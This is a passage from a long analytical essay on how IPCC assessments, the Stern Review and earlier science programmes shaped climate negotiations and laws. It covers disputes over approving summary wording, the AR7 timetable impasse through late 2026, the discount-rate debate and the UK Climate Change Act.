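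Other findings in the same summary became shorter or less direct.

| Draft | Approved text |
|---|---|
| Emissions rose faster in 2000–2010 than in each of the three decades before | Emissions kept rising from 1970 to 2010, with larger increases towards the end |
| Burning fossil fuels caused 80% of the growth in 2000–2010 | Fossil fuels and industrial processes caused about 78% of the growth in 1970–2010, and a similar share in 2000–2010 |
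| More than half the carbon dioxide emitted since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, came in the last 40 years | About half came in the last 40 years |
| 677 words on international cooperation | 233 words |

Saudi Arabia had argued for the longer period in the second row partly because it expected this to lower the share from fossil fuels, but the share barely fell. China had questioned the authors' high confidence in the third statement because emissions from forests are so uncertain. An author answered that the confidence applied to the share, not the tonnages, and the tonnages were removed. The approved versions are all accurate, but a minister would learn less from them.

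The economist Robert Stavins and a colleague were responsible for the section on international cooperation. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, Stavins (2014) describes a contact group that began at about 11 pm on the last Friday and had two hours to find acceptable wording. By his count, which starts from a later draft than the table does, the group removed almost 75% of the text. Many of the delegates were also treaty negotiators, and he thought this gave them a conflict of interest in judging research on their own treaties. An objection from one or two countries was enough to remove a sentence. In a follow-up post, *Understanding the IPCC*, he added that governments had not questioned the deleted passages on scientific grounds.

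The working group's three co-chairs replied in *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014) that the authors had agreed to the approved text and that the chapters were unchanged. This answers a charge of inaccuracy better than it answers Stavins's complaint, which was about omission. In PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the three, denied that policymakers had written the summary, but warned that the IPCC would become less relevant to policy unless it found a way to assess policies in texts that governments approve. Victor and others published the deleted figures in *Science*.

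### Comparing drafts with approved summaries

Berlin was not typical. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the drafts that governments received with the final text of eight summaries from the assessments of 2007 and 2013–14. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%, and sensitive passages often grew most. The 2013 text on total carbon dioxide emissions over time went from 145 words to 275, although China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil objected to the subject. Lahn (2021), in *Changing climate change*, reports that this was the last part of that summary to be approved, and that its authors had expected resistance and prepared for it.

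Mach and colleagues classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts by purpose. The summary's authors had made 598 of them before the meeting, in response to written comments, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. Changes made at the meeting were more often about relevance to policy. Field, one of the study's four authors, had co-chaired the group that wrote the summary, so the researchers were partly judging their own work. They had also chosen to study a calmer meeting than the one in Berlin.

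Word counts can't show whether added words make a finding clearer or vaguer. In 2022 Saudi Arabia tried at least seven times to insert "unabated" into a summary's sentences on cutting emissions, which would have limited those sentences to emissions that aren't captured. The summary grew from 31 pages to 53, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make it harder to use.

Field told Inside Climate News in *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* that the approval process is "a little jewel" because it lets scientists test their explanations on the people who will use them. De Pryck likewise finds that most government comments make the text clearer.

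### Have the projections been too cautious?

Critics also accuse the IPCC of understating the danger, as Fielder Cook (2023) did over the 2023 overview report in *Latest IPCC Report Downplays Risks and Hopeful Message*. At the report's approval session, Finland tried to add a line saying that fossil fuels are the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia blocked it, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

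Projections are a better test than wording because measurements can prove them wrong. The IPCC's projections have a mixed record. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave found in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (2012) that temperatures had closely followed the projections, but sea level had risen by 3.2 mm a year, compared with a central projection of 2 mm. In 1990, however, the IPCC expected warming of about 0.3°C a decade if emissions continued unchecked. The actual rate has been nearer 0.2°C, partly because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than it had assumed.

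Line-by-line approval is unlikely to be the main reason some projections were too low, since the numbers come from the chapters. In 2007 the authors left a possible acceleration of ice flow out of their sea-level range because they thought the published research was too limited to support a figure. Brysse and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, attribute such choices to scientists' own habits of restraint. Governments may still influence the chapters indirectly. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which an IPCC lead author co-wrote, suggests that rounds of critical comments lead authors to avoid clear statements.

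### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The IPCC's best-known error exaggerated a danger. A chapter of the 2007 volume on impacts described the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as very high. The claim came from a campaign group's report, not peer-reviewed research. Some reviewers had questioned it, but it stayed in the chapter. Governments never debated it because it was not in the summary.

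After the error became public, Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council reported in August 2010. Over the next two years, the IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting errors, tighter rules on sources outside the scientific journals and a policy on conflicts of interest. It also set up an executive committee to manage work between meetings and revised its procedures for reports (IPCC 2011). *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* treats these changes as an effort to restore credibility.

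The IPCC kept line-by-line approval. Its rules now require it to publish the drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished, so Hughes could quote what governments had asked for before the Berlin meeting. The contact groups still meet in private, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name the countries that speak in them.

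## Timing reports to decisions: IPCC cycles and climate treaties

The governments that approve the IPCC's summaries also decide when its reports come out. In each of the first six assessment cycles, governments agreed the dates within two years of starting, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the IPCC timetable. The seventh cycle began in July 2023 and they still have not agreed, because many think the dates will affect a decision under the Paris Agreement in 2028.

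### What negotiators did with six assessments

| Assessment | Decision | Had governments already set the date? | Fossil carbon dioxide emitted that year (billion tonnes, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, June–August 1990 | Climate convention, May 1992 | Partly, in December 1989 | 23 |
| Second, October–December 1995 | Kyoto Protocol, December 1997 | Yes, in April 1995 | 24 |
| Third, January–September 2001 | US rejection of Kyoto, March 2001 | No, a new president chose it | 26 |
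| Fourth, February–November 2007 | Copenhagen Accord, December 2009 | No, they set it in December 2007 | 32 |
| Fifth, September 2013–November 2014 | Paris Agreement, December 2015 | Yes, in December 2011 | 36 |
| Sixth, August 2021–March 2023 | First global stocktake, December 2023 | Yes, in December 2015 | 38 |

In December 1989 the UN General Assembly called the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro and urged governments to prepare a climate convention. Formal talks began only after the IPCC's first assessment, so the report affected the timing of the talks more than the decision to hold them or the terms they produced. The IPCC had calculated that holding carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at its 1990 level would require cutting emissions by more than 60% immediately. But the United States refused binding targets, and the convention gave rich countries only a loosely worded aim of returning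 to their 1990 emissions by 2000.

Negotiators used the IPCC's second assessment more openly than the first. At a conference in Geneva in July 1996, most ministers endorsed it and called for legally binding targets, and the American delegation cited the science in backing them. These statements are better evidence of the report's influence than its timing alone, though the Clinton administration was already sympathetic. Bargaining determined the size of the cuts agreed in Kyoto, which averaged about 5% for rich countries.

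President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto on 13 March 2001, days after governments had approved the third assessment's volume on cutting emissions. In a letter to four senators, he objected that the treaty exempted China and India and would harm the American economy. He also mentioned that the science was incomplete. In May the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the IPCC's main conclusions. The academy broadly confirmed them in June, but Bush did not change his mind, so doubts about the science can hardly have been decisive. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the American exit from climate bodies likewise attributes domestic opposition to the treaty's treatment of developing countries. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 against exempting them in 1997, before Kyoto was finished.

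The last part of the IPCC's fourth assessment came out in November 2007, about two weeks before a conference in Bali that gave governments two years to reach a new agreement. The European Union wanted the Bali decision to include the assessment's range for rich countries' emissions cuts, 25 to 40% by 2020. The United States and others refused, and the compromise was a footnote citing the pages that contained the range. Two years later in Copenhagen, a small group of leaders wrote an accord that the full conference noted but did not adopt. The accord referred to a "scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, although the IPCC had never recommended a limit.

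The Kyoto and Copenhagen conferences each took place about two years after the last volume of an IPCC assessment, and the science was stronger by Copenhagen. The interval therefore can't explain why only Kyoto produced binding targets. At Copenhagen, President Obama could not back a promise with a climate law because the Senate had not passed one, and China and the United States disagreed about outside verification of emissions.

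Before the Paris Agreement, IPCC authors spent two years answering negotiators' questions in a series of meetings that governments had timed to follow the fifth assessment. Carbon Brief reports that people credit that assessment with informing the agreement's temperature goal. Politics explains more of the agreement's other terms than the assessment does. China and the United States had jointly announced their targets in November 2014, and each country in the agreement chose its own pledge. Obama argued that the agreement imposed no binding legal obligations on the United States and so did not need Senate approval.

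The Paris Agreement also created the global stocktake, a review of collective progress every five years that is meant to guide the next national pledges. The decision that concluded the first stocktake, in Dubai in 2023, repeats the IPCC sixth assessment's estimate that keeping warming to 1.5°C requires emission cuts of 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors attended the stocktake's workshops and rebutted some countries' arguments. Negotiators had never used an IPCC report so directly, but it was one of many inputs, including work by the International Energy Agency and Oxfam that governments submitted.

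### Emissions kept rising

Fossil carbon dioxide emissions grew from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025. They rose by roughly 1% a year in the 1990s, by nearly 3% a year in the 2000s and by less than 1% a year over the past decade. The climate treaties explain little of this pattern, although growth was fastest after Kyoto and slowest after Paris. Kyoto set no limit for China, whose coal-fired industrial boom produced most of the increase in the 2000s. Emissions had already levelled off in 2014 and 2015, before the Paris Agreement took effect, as China's coal use stopped growing.

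Global emissions might have been higher without the treaties. The world total is a poor measure of what a report achieved, because a finding has to influence negotiations, national laws and investment before it can change what power stations emit. But these figures do show that better-timed assessments have not been enough to make emissions fall.

### Villach, October 1985

The scientists who met for a week in Villach, Austria, in October 1985 had no treaty session to prepare for, yet many histories treat their conference as the point at which climate change became a political issue. *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz 1997) examined the usual explanations, including that the scientists had reached a new consensus, that they had counted other greenhouse gases as well as carbon dioxide, and that they came from many countries.

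She concluded that the science had not changed much. The Villach group did warn that serious warming would come sooner than the American panel of 1983 had projected, but mainly because it added methane, CFCs and other gases to the carbon dioxide. Researchers had already published estimates of what those gases would do, so the combined effect was newer to ministers than to specialists.

Franz attributes the group's more urgent conclusions to this new emphasis, the group's international membership and a sense that governments might now act on global environmental problems. Governments had signed a first convention on the ozone layer that March. Several participants then promoted the findings wherever they could, helped by the hot American summer of 1988. That year, a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005.

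The conditions that encouraged the scientists may also have made governments more receptive. If so, Villach was partly a result of the change it is supposed to have caused. Franz adds that the debate of the late 1980s had little in common with the group's conclusions. Officials seem to have needed Villach as an international statement they could cite.

### The acid rain programme

Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980 to spend ten years studying what acid rain was doing to the United States. The program cost more than $500 million. In November 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed amendments to the Clean Air Act that required power plants to cut sulphur dioxide emissions sharply. NAPAP published its final integrated assessment in 1991, after the law had passed, and has since been a standard example of science that was irrelevant to policy.

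This judgement looks right on whether to act and how much to cut. Since the first half of the 1980s, bills in Congress had proposed cuts of around 10 million tons, the figure in the final law. They failed because President Reagan opposed them and because the Senate's Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, came from West Virginia, a coal state. By 1989, independently of NAPAP, Reagan had left office, Bush had promised to be an environmental president, and the Senate had a new majority leader from Maine, where acid rain was falling on the lakes.

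The programme still influenced the law. The amendments gave power plants tradable permits to emit sulphur dioxide, and the number many plants received depended on their emission rate in 1985. The statute defines that rate as the one recorded in NAPAP's emissions inventory. Congress would have needed such a record, and NAPAP already had one. Its scientists had also presented their technical reports at a conference in February 1990, while Congress was still working on the bill, so legislators could have known the main findings without the final volume.

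Publishing those findings on time might not have helped the bill. NAPAP found serious damage in some lakes and in high mountain spruce forests but no general decline of American forests, which was less damage than many campaigners had feared. Opponents could have used this to argue for a smaller cut. Although the final report had little effect, the programme had probably helped opponents for most of the decade by giving the Reagan administration a reason to wait. The administration could answer each new bill by saying that the research was unfinished.

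### Will the seventh assessment be ready for 2028?

The second global stocktake started collecting information in November 2026. A technical phase runs from June 2027 to June 2028, and the political phase ends at the COP33 climate summit in November 2028. The first stocktake's closing decision invited the IPCC to consider how to align its work with later stocktakes. This was only an invitation, because the IPCC's members set its timetable by consensus.

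Governments failed to agree a timetable at six meetings in a row, from Istanbul in January 2024 to Addis Ababa in October 2026. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, an account from an NGO network that sympathises with the slower schedule, lists the four options left at Addis Ababa:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions | Volumes ready before COP33 |
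|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

*IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. The Netherlands told the Bangkok meeting in March 2026 that publishing after the stocktake would make the assessment much less relevant to policy.

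Countries that oppose the faster schedule say it would shut out poorer ones. They argue that governments with few climate scientists would have to review overlapping drafts, and that researchers in developing countries, who often take longer to get into journals, would miss the cut-off for published work. India and Saudi Arabia also say that the IPCC does not exist to serve the stocktake. The IPCC's co-chairs reply that they overlapped the reviews deliberately so that experts could compare drafts. Climate Analytics (2025), which favours the faster schedule, calculates that the cycle would last about six and a half years, similar to the previous two.

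Kari De Pryck, who has studied how governments approve IPCC texts, told Carbon Brief that there is clearly obstruction but that some of the points about inclusion are legitimate. The record supports both claims. In Lima in October 2025, the co-chairs offered longer review periods and the talks still ended in deadlock, which suggests that review time was not the only concern, although the offer delayed the last volume by only about two months. Saudi Arabia has also spent decades trying to soften IPCC summaries. But before the IPCC met online in December 2026, more than 30 African countries warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) that fewer than ten had managed to take part.

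Under all four options, only the physical science volume would be finished before the stocktake's technical phase ends. Antigua and Barbuda proposed finishing everything by April 2028, but that schedule did not reach the final list. The dispute is therefore only about whether ministers will have the volumes on impacts and emissions for the last few months of political talks. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the climate convention's secretariat, told Carbon Brief that getting them then is already rather late, since countries can say they had too little time to read such long reports. He still expects that publication in 2028 would put more pressure on them to be ambitious.

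If the volumes are late, governments can cite the 2022 reports, the UN's annual review of the gap between pledges and targets, or the IPCC's special report on cities, due in March 2027. Hare fears that they would also cite weaker sources. The main loss would be authority, because a delegation cannot easily dispute a sentence that its own government approved a few months earlier, and the up-to-date substitutes have not been through government approval.

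### The position at the end of 2026

The dispute over dates now extends to the budget. Some countries object to budgets that seem to favour one schedule, and the Addis Ababa meeting ended without a budget for 2027. Without one, the secretariat could not have spent the money it already had. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting reports that Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, called it a "profound disappointment". *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that scientists working on the new reports warned about funding and delays in an open letter in November.

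Early on 4 December, governments agreed a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise". They postponed the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea had said in April that publishing everything in time for the stocktake would require a decision by the end of 2026. Publishing everything in time now looks unlikely, though authors have continued drafting and governments have not formally ruled it out.

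The United States is not part of these talks in any practical sense. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), President Trump ordered agencies to leave the IPCC, the climate convention and dozens of other bodies. The legal effect differs from one to the next. The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), and its withdrawal from the convention is set for 27 February 2027, according to a second notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The IPCC has no exit procedure. In a statement the day after the memorandum, it noted that participation is voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, so a later president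 could simply send a delegation again.

American officials stopped taking part in 2025, when they missed the meetings in Hangzhou and Lima, the first IPCC plenaries without them since 1988. The United States had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, some $67 million, but it paid nothing in 2025. American scientists are still involved. AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* describes how a network of American universities nominated 282 authors for the seventh assessment after the State Department stopped doing so. Carbon Brief counts 55 authors from American institutions across the assessment's three volumes.

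The assessment will therefore draw on American experts, but the US government will not have agreed to it. If the government stays away, it will have no say over the wording of the summaries and can say it never agreed to them. Its absence has not made it easier to reach consensus on the timetable, which other countries were already blocking.

### Long reports or frequent ones

The IPCC foresaw that its cycles, which last six or seven years, could only occasionally match the stocktake, which comes every five. In 2017 governments considered five-year cycles, ten-year cycles with an update halfway, and seven-year cycles with special reports for the stocktake. Bomzan writes that the group they set up to choose ended in deadlock. At a meeting in Istanbul in January 2024, governments considered replacing the assessment with a series of shorter special reports but kept the usual format, according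 to Carbon Brief's news story *IPCC*.

Long reports let authors check physical science, impacts and remedies against each other, and they are harder to dismiss as selective. They also give countries with small delegations one large task instead of many small ones. The governments now complaining of overload would have a stronger case if every short report needed its own line-by-line approval.

The findings in an IPCC report go out of date at different speeds. The 2013 report gave the same likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide as the American panel of 1979. But solar power became several times cheaper in the decade before 2020, and national policies can change with an election. A government preparing a pledge therefore loses little by using a six-year-old estimate of the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, but may be badly misled by equally old findings on solar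 costs or national policies. It would make sense to keep the full assessment of physical science on a slow cycle and to update the findings on emissions, costs and policies before each stocktake. These updates would be the most useful but also the most difficult to approve, because governments fight hardest over these subjects, as they did in Berlin in 2014.

The ozone treaty avoids much of this trouble because its text ties its expert panels' work to its review schedule. Climate negotiators could ask for a similar rule, with a deadline early enough for the technical phase. But they would need agreement from the countries now resisting the 2028 date, which have little reason to give up a veto over the schedule.

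## Adding an economic case: the Stern Review and climate law

The IPCC estimates how much the planet may warm and what cutting emissions may cost, but it does not tell governments whether the cuts are worth the money. In July 2005 Gordon Brown, Britain's finance minister, asked Nicholas Stern to work that out. Stern was head of the government's economic service and a former chief economist of the World Bank. He and a team of officials published the almost 700-page Stern Review on 30 October 2006.

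People expect environment ministries to favour climate measures, whereas finance ministries had often resisted them because of the cost. A Treasury report that found emissions cuts affordable was therefore more credible to businesses and other finance ministries than the same report from the environment department would have been. Brown probably also wanted the report to protect him politically. Carter and Childs recount in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur* how businesses fought the energy levy he proposed in 1999, and how protests over fuel prices nearly brought the country to a standstill the following year.

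But one government commissioned, wrote and published the Review, without the outside approval that IPCC summaries go through. The Centre for Public Impact's *Green legislation* describes the Review's purpose as establishing the economic case for action, so a sceptic could suspect that Brown, who chose the author, had also decided the conclusion in advance.

### What "5 to 20%" means

Stern estimated that the damage from unchecked climate change would be equivalent to losing at least 5% of the world's output every year, "now and forever", and possibly 20% or more. Cutting emissions enough to avoid the worst effects would cost about 1% of output a year.

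Stern's team calculated the 5% by running a computer model many times, drawing different values each time for uncertain quantities such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Each run produced a path for consumption per person. The team averaged the well-being across these paths, then found the steady, certain path that would give the same well-being. That path was 5 to 20% lower with climate change than without it. This means people would be as well off living with climate change as they would be giving up that share of their consumption every year, starting now, if doing so could eliminate it. The 5% is therefore an equivalent loss applied to every year, rather than a forecast for any particular year.

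| What the estimate includes | Equivalent loss of consumption |
|---|---|
| Effects on goods and services with a market price | 5% |
| Also health and the environment | 11% |
| Also stronger natural feedbacks, such as methane from thawing soil | 14% |
| Also extra weight for losses in poor countries | About 20% |

The actual losses would be small for decades and very large after that. Stern later calculated that, with the Review's central values, more than 90% of the total came after 2200. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on how much the well-being of people two centuries from now should count today.

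The 1% estimate was uncertain too. Dietz and Stern (2008), in *Why Economic Analysis Supports Strong Action on Climate Change*, gave a range from a saving of 2% of output to a cost of 4%.

### Deriving the discount rate

To compare a cost today with a benefit in 100 years, economists use a discount rate, the rate at which an extra dollar of consumption loses value with each year of delay. The usual formula goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey.

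Suppose consumption per person grows at a rate g, so that after t years it is e^(gt) times what it is now. An extra dollar does less good to someone richer. How much less depends on inequality aversion, written η (eta): if one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra dollar is worth 2^η times less to the richer one. By year t, growth has therefore multiplied the dollar's value by e^(−ηgt). Pure time preference, written δ (delta), reduces the value further simply because the dollar comes later, by a factor of e^(−δt). Multiplying the two gives

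value of a dollar in year t = e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

so the discount rate is

r = δ + ηg.

Stern set δ at 0.1%, which allows only for the chance that an unrelated disaster wipes out humanity. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3%, his discount rate was 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had modelled the economics of climate change for three decades, used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2 in his 2007 model. With growth of 2%, his rate was 5.5%.

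At a discount rate of 1.4%, preventing a flood that would do $1 million of damage 100 years from now is worth $1 million ÷ 1.014^100 today, or about $249,000. At 5.5%, it is worth about $4,700. A government that used Stern's lower rate could therefore justify spending $200,000 now to prevent the flood, while one that used Nordhaus's higher rate could not justify spending $5,000.

### Nordhaus, Dasgupta and Weitzman

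In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) objected that the case for immediate deep emissions cuts depended decisively on a near-zero time preference. He thought the discount rate should match the returns people actually earn on investments. If other investments pay 5 or 6% a year, he argued, the world does better to make those first and tighten limits on carbon gradually as it gets richer.

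The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta tested how much of the gap this explained. Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, published figures from Nordhaus for the damage done by one more ton of carbon:

| Calculation | Damage per ton of carbon |
|---|---|
| Nordhaus's model with his own values at the time | $13 |
| The same model with Stern's time preference | $150 |
| The same, with a more alarming worst case | $400 |
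| Stern's central case | $310 |

Changing the time preference alone raises the figure more than elevenfold, which supports Nordhaus. But assuming a more pessimistic worst case then more than doubles it, so the result depended on more than ethical values.

Dasgupta accepted Stern's time preference but rejected his inequality aversion. He imagined an economy with no risk in which investment always earns 4%. If people save the right amount, the discount rate equals that return. With Stern's values of 0.1% for time preference and 1 for inequality aversion, consumption should then grow at (4 − 0.1) ÷ 1 = 3.9% a year. Output is 4% of the capital stock, and the stock must grow by 3.9%, so people would have to save 3.9 ÷ 4, or 97.5%, of everything they produce, whereas Britain was saving about 15%.

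The saving rate of 97.5% is absurdly high partly because the imaginary economy has no technical progress. When technology makes later generations richer anyway, the present generation has less reason to save for them. Using a global economic model, Kathryn Smith found an implied saving rate of 26% with a higher value of η that Stern later adopted.

Dasgupta's other complaint, that Stern had not shown how his results changed with η, was harder to answer. When Stern's team did so after publication, the central loss fell from 10.4% of consumption with η at 1 to 3.3% with η at 2. That is still more than the 1% cost of action, but the margin is far smaller and well within the uncertainty about costs. Dasgupta had also pointed out that η measures aversion to risk as well as to inequality, so raising it could strengthen the case for action if the dangers were bad enough. The team's results partly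 support this. When the team assumed that damage rises much more steeply with temperature, the loss stayed near 30% for either value of η.

Martin Weitzman of Harvard reduced the argument to one line of arithmetic. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, asked whether it is worth giving up 1% of output now to avoid losing 5% of a larger output in a century:

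benefit ÷ cost = 5 × e^(100 × (g − r))

With Stern's values, the discount rate (r) exceeds the growth rate (g) by only 0.1 percentage points and the benefits are 4.5 times the costs, so the investment is excellent. Weitzman thought most economists would choose something like 2% for the rate of pure time preference (δ), 2 for the elasticity of marginal utility (η) and 2% for growth. Those values raise r to 6%, and the benefits fall to about 0.1 times the costs.

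Even so, Weitzman was more sympathetic to Stern's policy than this suggests. He put the chance of more than 6°C of warming within a century at about 3%, and nobody could say how bad that would be. Cutting emissions was therefore more like buying insurance than saving. He suspected that a fear of catastrophe had driven the Review, and that Stern had chosen low values to get a matching result from an ordinary model. He thought Stern might be right for the wrong reasons. He advised increasing cuts steadily for a decade or two while scientists looked for early signs of disaster.

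Stern accepted the comparison with insurance and said it had always been his main argument. Dietz and Stern wrote that the most important question was whether a premium of about 1% was worth paying to reduce the risks, and that the worst possible damage was far greater than the highest possible cost of prevention. They complained that critics had ignored the Review's warnings against taking its model literally. Their account of the Review is fair, but the 5 to 20% figure that made headlines came from the model.

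Their defence of the low time preference is stronger. Market interest rates reflect what individuals choose for themselves over a few decades, and people not yet born don't borrow or lend. A δ of 2% would also give someone born in 1995 half the weight of someone born in 1960, which few would defend as a principle. In *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, Stern (2014) still accused economists of making serious errors when they applied standard discounting to the climate.

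### Where economists stand now

Opinion has moved part of the way towards Stern since 2007. In a survey that Moritz Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, about 200 specialists said what discount rate governments should use for the long term, and the median answer was 2%. At that rate, the $1 million flood is worth about $138,000 today, slightly closer to Stern's figure than to Nordhaus's.

Published estimates of the damage done by a ton of carbon still vary widely. *Meta-emulation* (2025) draws on 14,152 of them from 446 papers. The papers' values for pure time preference cluster around 0, 1, 1.5 and 3%. For inequality aversion, the papers most often use about 1.5, whereas the specialists surveyed prefer 1, which Weitzman had put at the bottom of any economist's range.

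Estimates of the damage have risen too. Stern's $310 per ton of carbon is about $85 per ton of carbon dioxide. In 2023, using a 2% discount rate, EPA estimated about $190, which is higher even after adjusting for inflation. (In 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to stop using such figures wherever the law allowed.) The damage per ton is also much higher in the 2023 version of Nordhaus's model than in his earlier ones, and the recommended emissions are lower.

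### Did the Review produce the Climate Change Act?

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 was the first national law to bind a government to long-term cuts in emissions. It set a target for 2050, required five-year limits called carbon budgets, and created an independent Committee on Climate Change to advise on them. The government's explanatory notes to the *Climate Change Act 2008* (2008) cite the Stern Review as the economic case for action, but the dates suggest that the Review played a smaller role than the notes imply.

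| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2004 | Two Friends of the Earth campaigners think of a law with carbon budgets |
| May 2005 | The group launches its campaign, the Big Ask; the environment secretary rejects the idea |
| July 2005 | Brown commissions the Stern Review |
| 1 September 2006 | David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, calls for a climate bill |
| Mid-October 2006 | The Labour government announces that it will legislate |
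| 30 October 2006 | Stern publishes the Review |
| 15 November 2006 | The bill appears in the government's programme for the year |
| March 2007 | The government publishes a draft, with a 60% cut by 2050 |
| October 2008 | The government raises the target to 80%, and the Commons votes for the bill by 463 to 3 |

Carter and Childs reconstructed these events from campaign papers and interviews with campaigners, ministers and officials. They found that competition between the parties was decisive. Cameron was using the environment to soften his party's image, and Brown, who wanted to be prime minister, had to respond. David Miliband, the environment secretary, was at first unconvinced that a law was the right tool. By September 2006, 380 MPs had signed a motion for a bill, and colleagues heard Miliband say privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea". He announced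 the legislation within six weeks of Cameron's call.

Mike Childs helped run the campaign, so he had an interest in finding that it worked. But Miliband publicly credited Friends of the Earth, and many of the ministers and officials involved agreed at a later seminar held by the Institute for Government, a think tank. Carter and Childs also call the campaign only one of several factors, and they list the Review among the events that made climate change seem urgent.

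Stern could have influenced the decision before the Review appeared, since he worked inside the government and had released a discussion paper in January 2006. The content of the law is therefore a better test of his influence than the dates. His main recommendation was a price on carbon, which the Act did not set. Carbon budgets came from Bryony Worthington, one of the two campaigners, whom Miliband then hired to help draft the bill. Cameron had proposed the independent committee five days before the Review appeared. A royal commission had recommended the 60% target in 2000, and the government had adopted it in 2003.

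The Review probably did more to support the later, tougher target. According to an LSE briefing (2014), when the new committee advised a cut of at least 80%, it estimated the cost at 1 to 2% of national output in 2050 and noted that this was of the same order as Stern's figures. A minister could then present a much larger cut as costing roughly what the Treasury had already called affordable. Without Stern, the government would very probably still have promised a climate bill in the autumn of 2006, but it might have found the 80% target harder to defend in October 2008, during a banking crisis. The dispute over discounting had no visible effect on the vote.

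### Australia's carbon price

Australia had a review much like Stern's, but the result was very different. In April 2007 the state governments and Kevin Rudd, then leader of the opposition, commissioned the economist Ross Garnaut to study what climate change would cost the country. He reported in September 2008, by which time Rudd was prime minister. Garnaut used discount rates of about 1.4% and 2.7%, found that Australia would gain from a strong global agreement, and recommended making companies buy permits to emit.

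Rudd's bill for such a scheme failed twice in the Senate in 2009. The Greens thought it too weak. The conservative opposition had agreed to a deal, but then Tony Abbott, who opposed it, won the party's leadership by a single vote. Rudd shelved the plan and lost his job in 2010. His successor, Julia Gillard, promised before that year's election that there would be no carbon tax, then needed the Greens to form a government. Garnaut advised the committee that negotiated a carbon price, which Parliament passed. It began in July 2012 at A$23 a tonne. Abbott won the 2013 election by promising to abolish it and did so in July 2014.

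The Garnaut Review influenced the design of Australia's law more directly than the Stern Review influenced Britain's, yet the Australian law lasted only two years. Britain's main parties were competing to look greener when its law passed, while one of Australia's main parties had decided to win votes by fighting the law there. Australia's carbon price also raised electricity bills at once, whereas Britain's 2050 target cost voters nothing immediately. And Australia relied on coal for most of its electricity and much of its export income. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most, but the quality of the economic argument is unlikely to explain why Australia's law didn't last.

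### The Act in late 2026

Britain's cross-party agreement has now ended as well. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Act if her party wins the next general election. Parliament had raised the Act's target to net zero in 2019. Ward (2025), who works at a research institute that Stern chairs, disputed her reasons in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. In July 2026 Badenoch vowed to exclude would-be candidates who support net-zero policies, according to *Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs* (Barber, 2026), published on a left-wing news site. A motion by the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie to repeal the Act was on the Commons agenda for 2 September, according to UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026), though such motions rarely lead to a law. By early December the party was requiring all its candidates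 to commit to scrapping the 2050 target, according to *Kemi Badenoch is a climate denier* (Bright, 2026), a hostile newsletter article.

The Act remains in force, and Labour's majority protects it until the next election, due by August 2029. Badenoch says that climate change is real, but she objects that the Act raises Britain's costs without reducing the world's emissions. Stern's comparison does little to answer her, because he weighed the cost of action by the whole world against damage to the whole world. Britain produces about 1% of global emissions, so it pays for its own cuts but receives almost none of the benefit unless other countries make cuts too. Defenders of the Act have to show that it encourages other countries to cut emissions, or that clean energy is worth having for other reasons.

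## Giving the public a target: the IPCC report on 1.5°C

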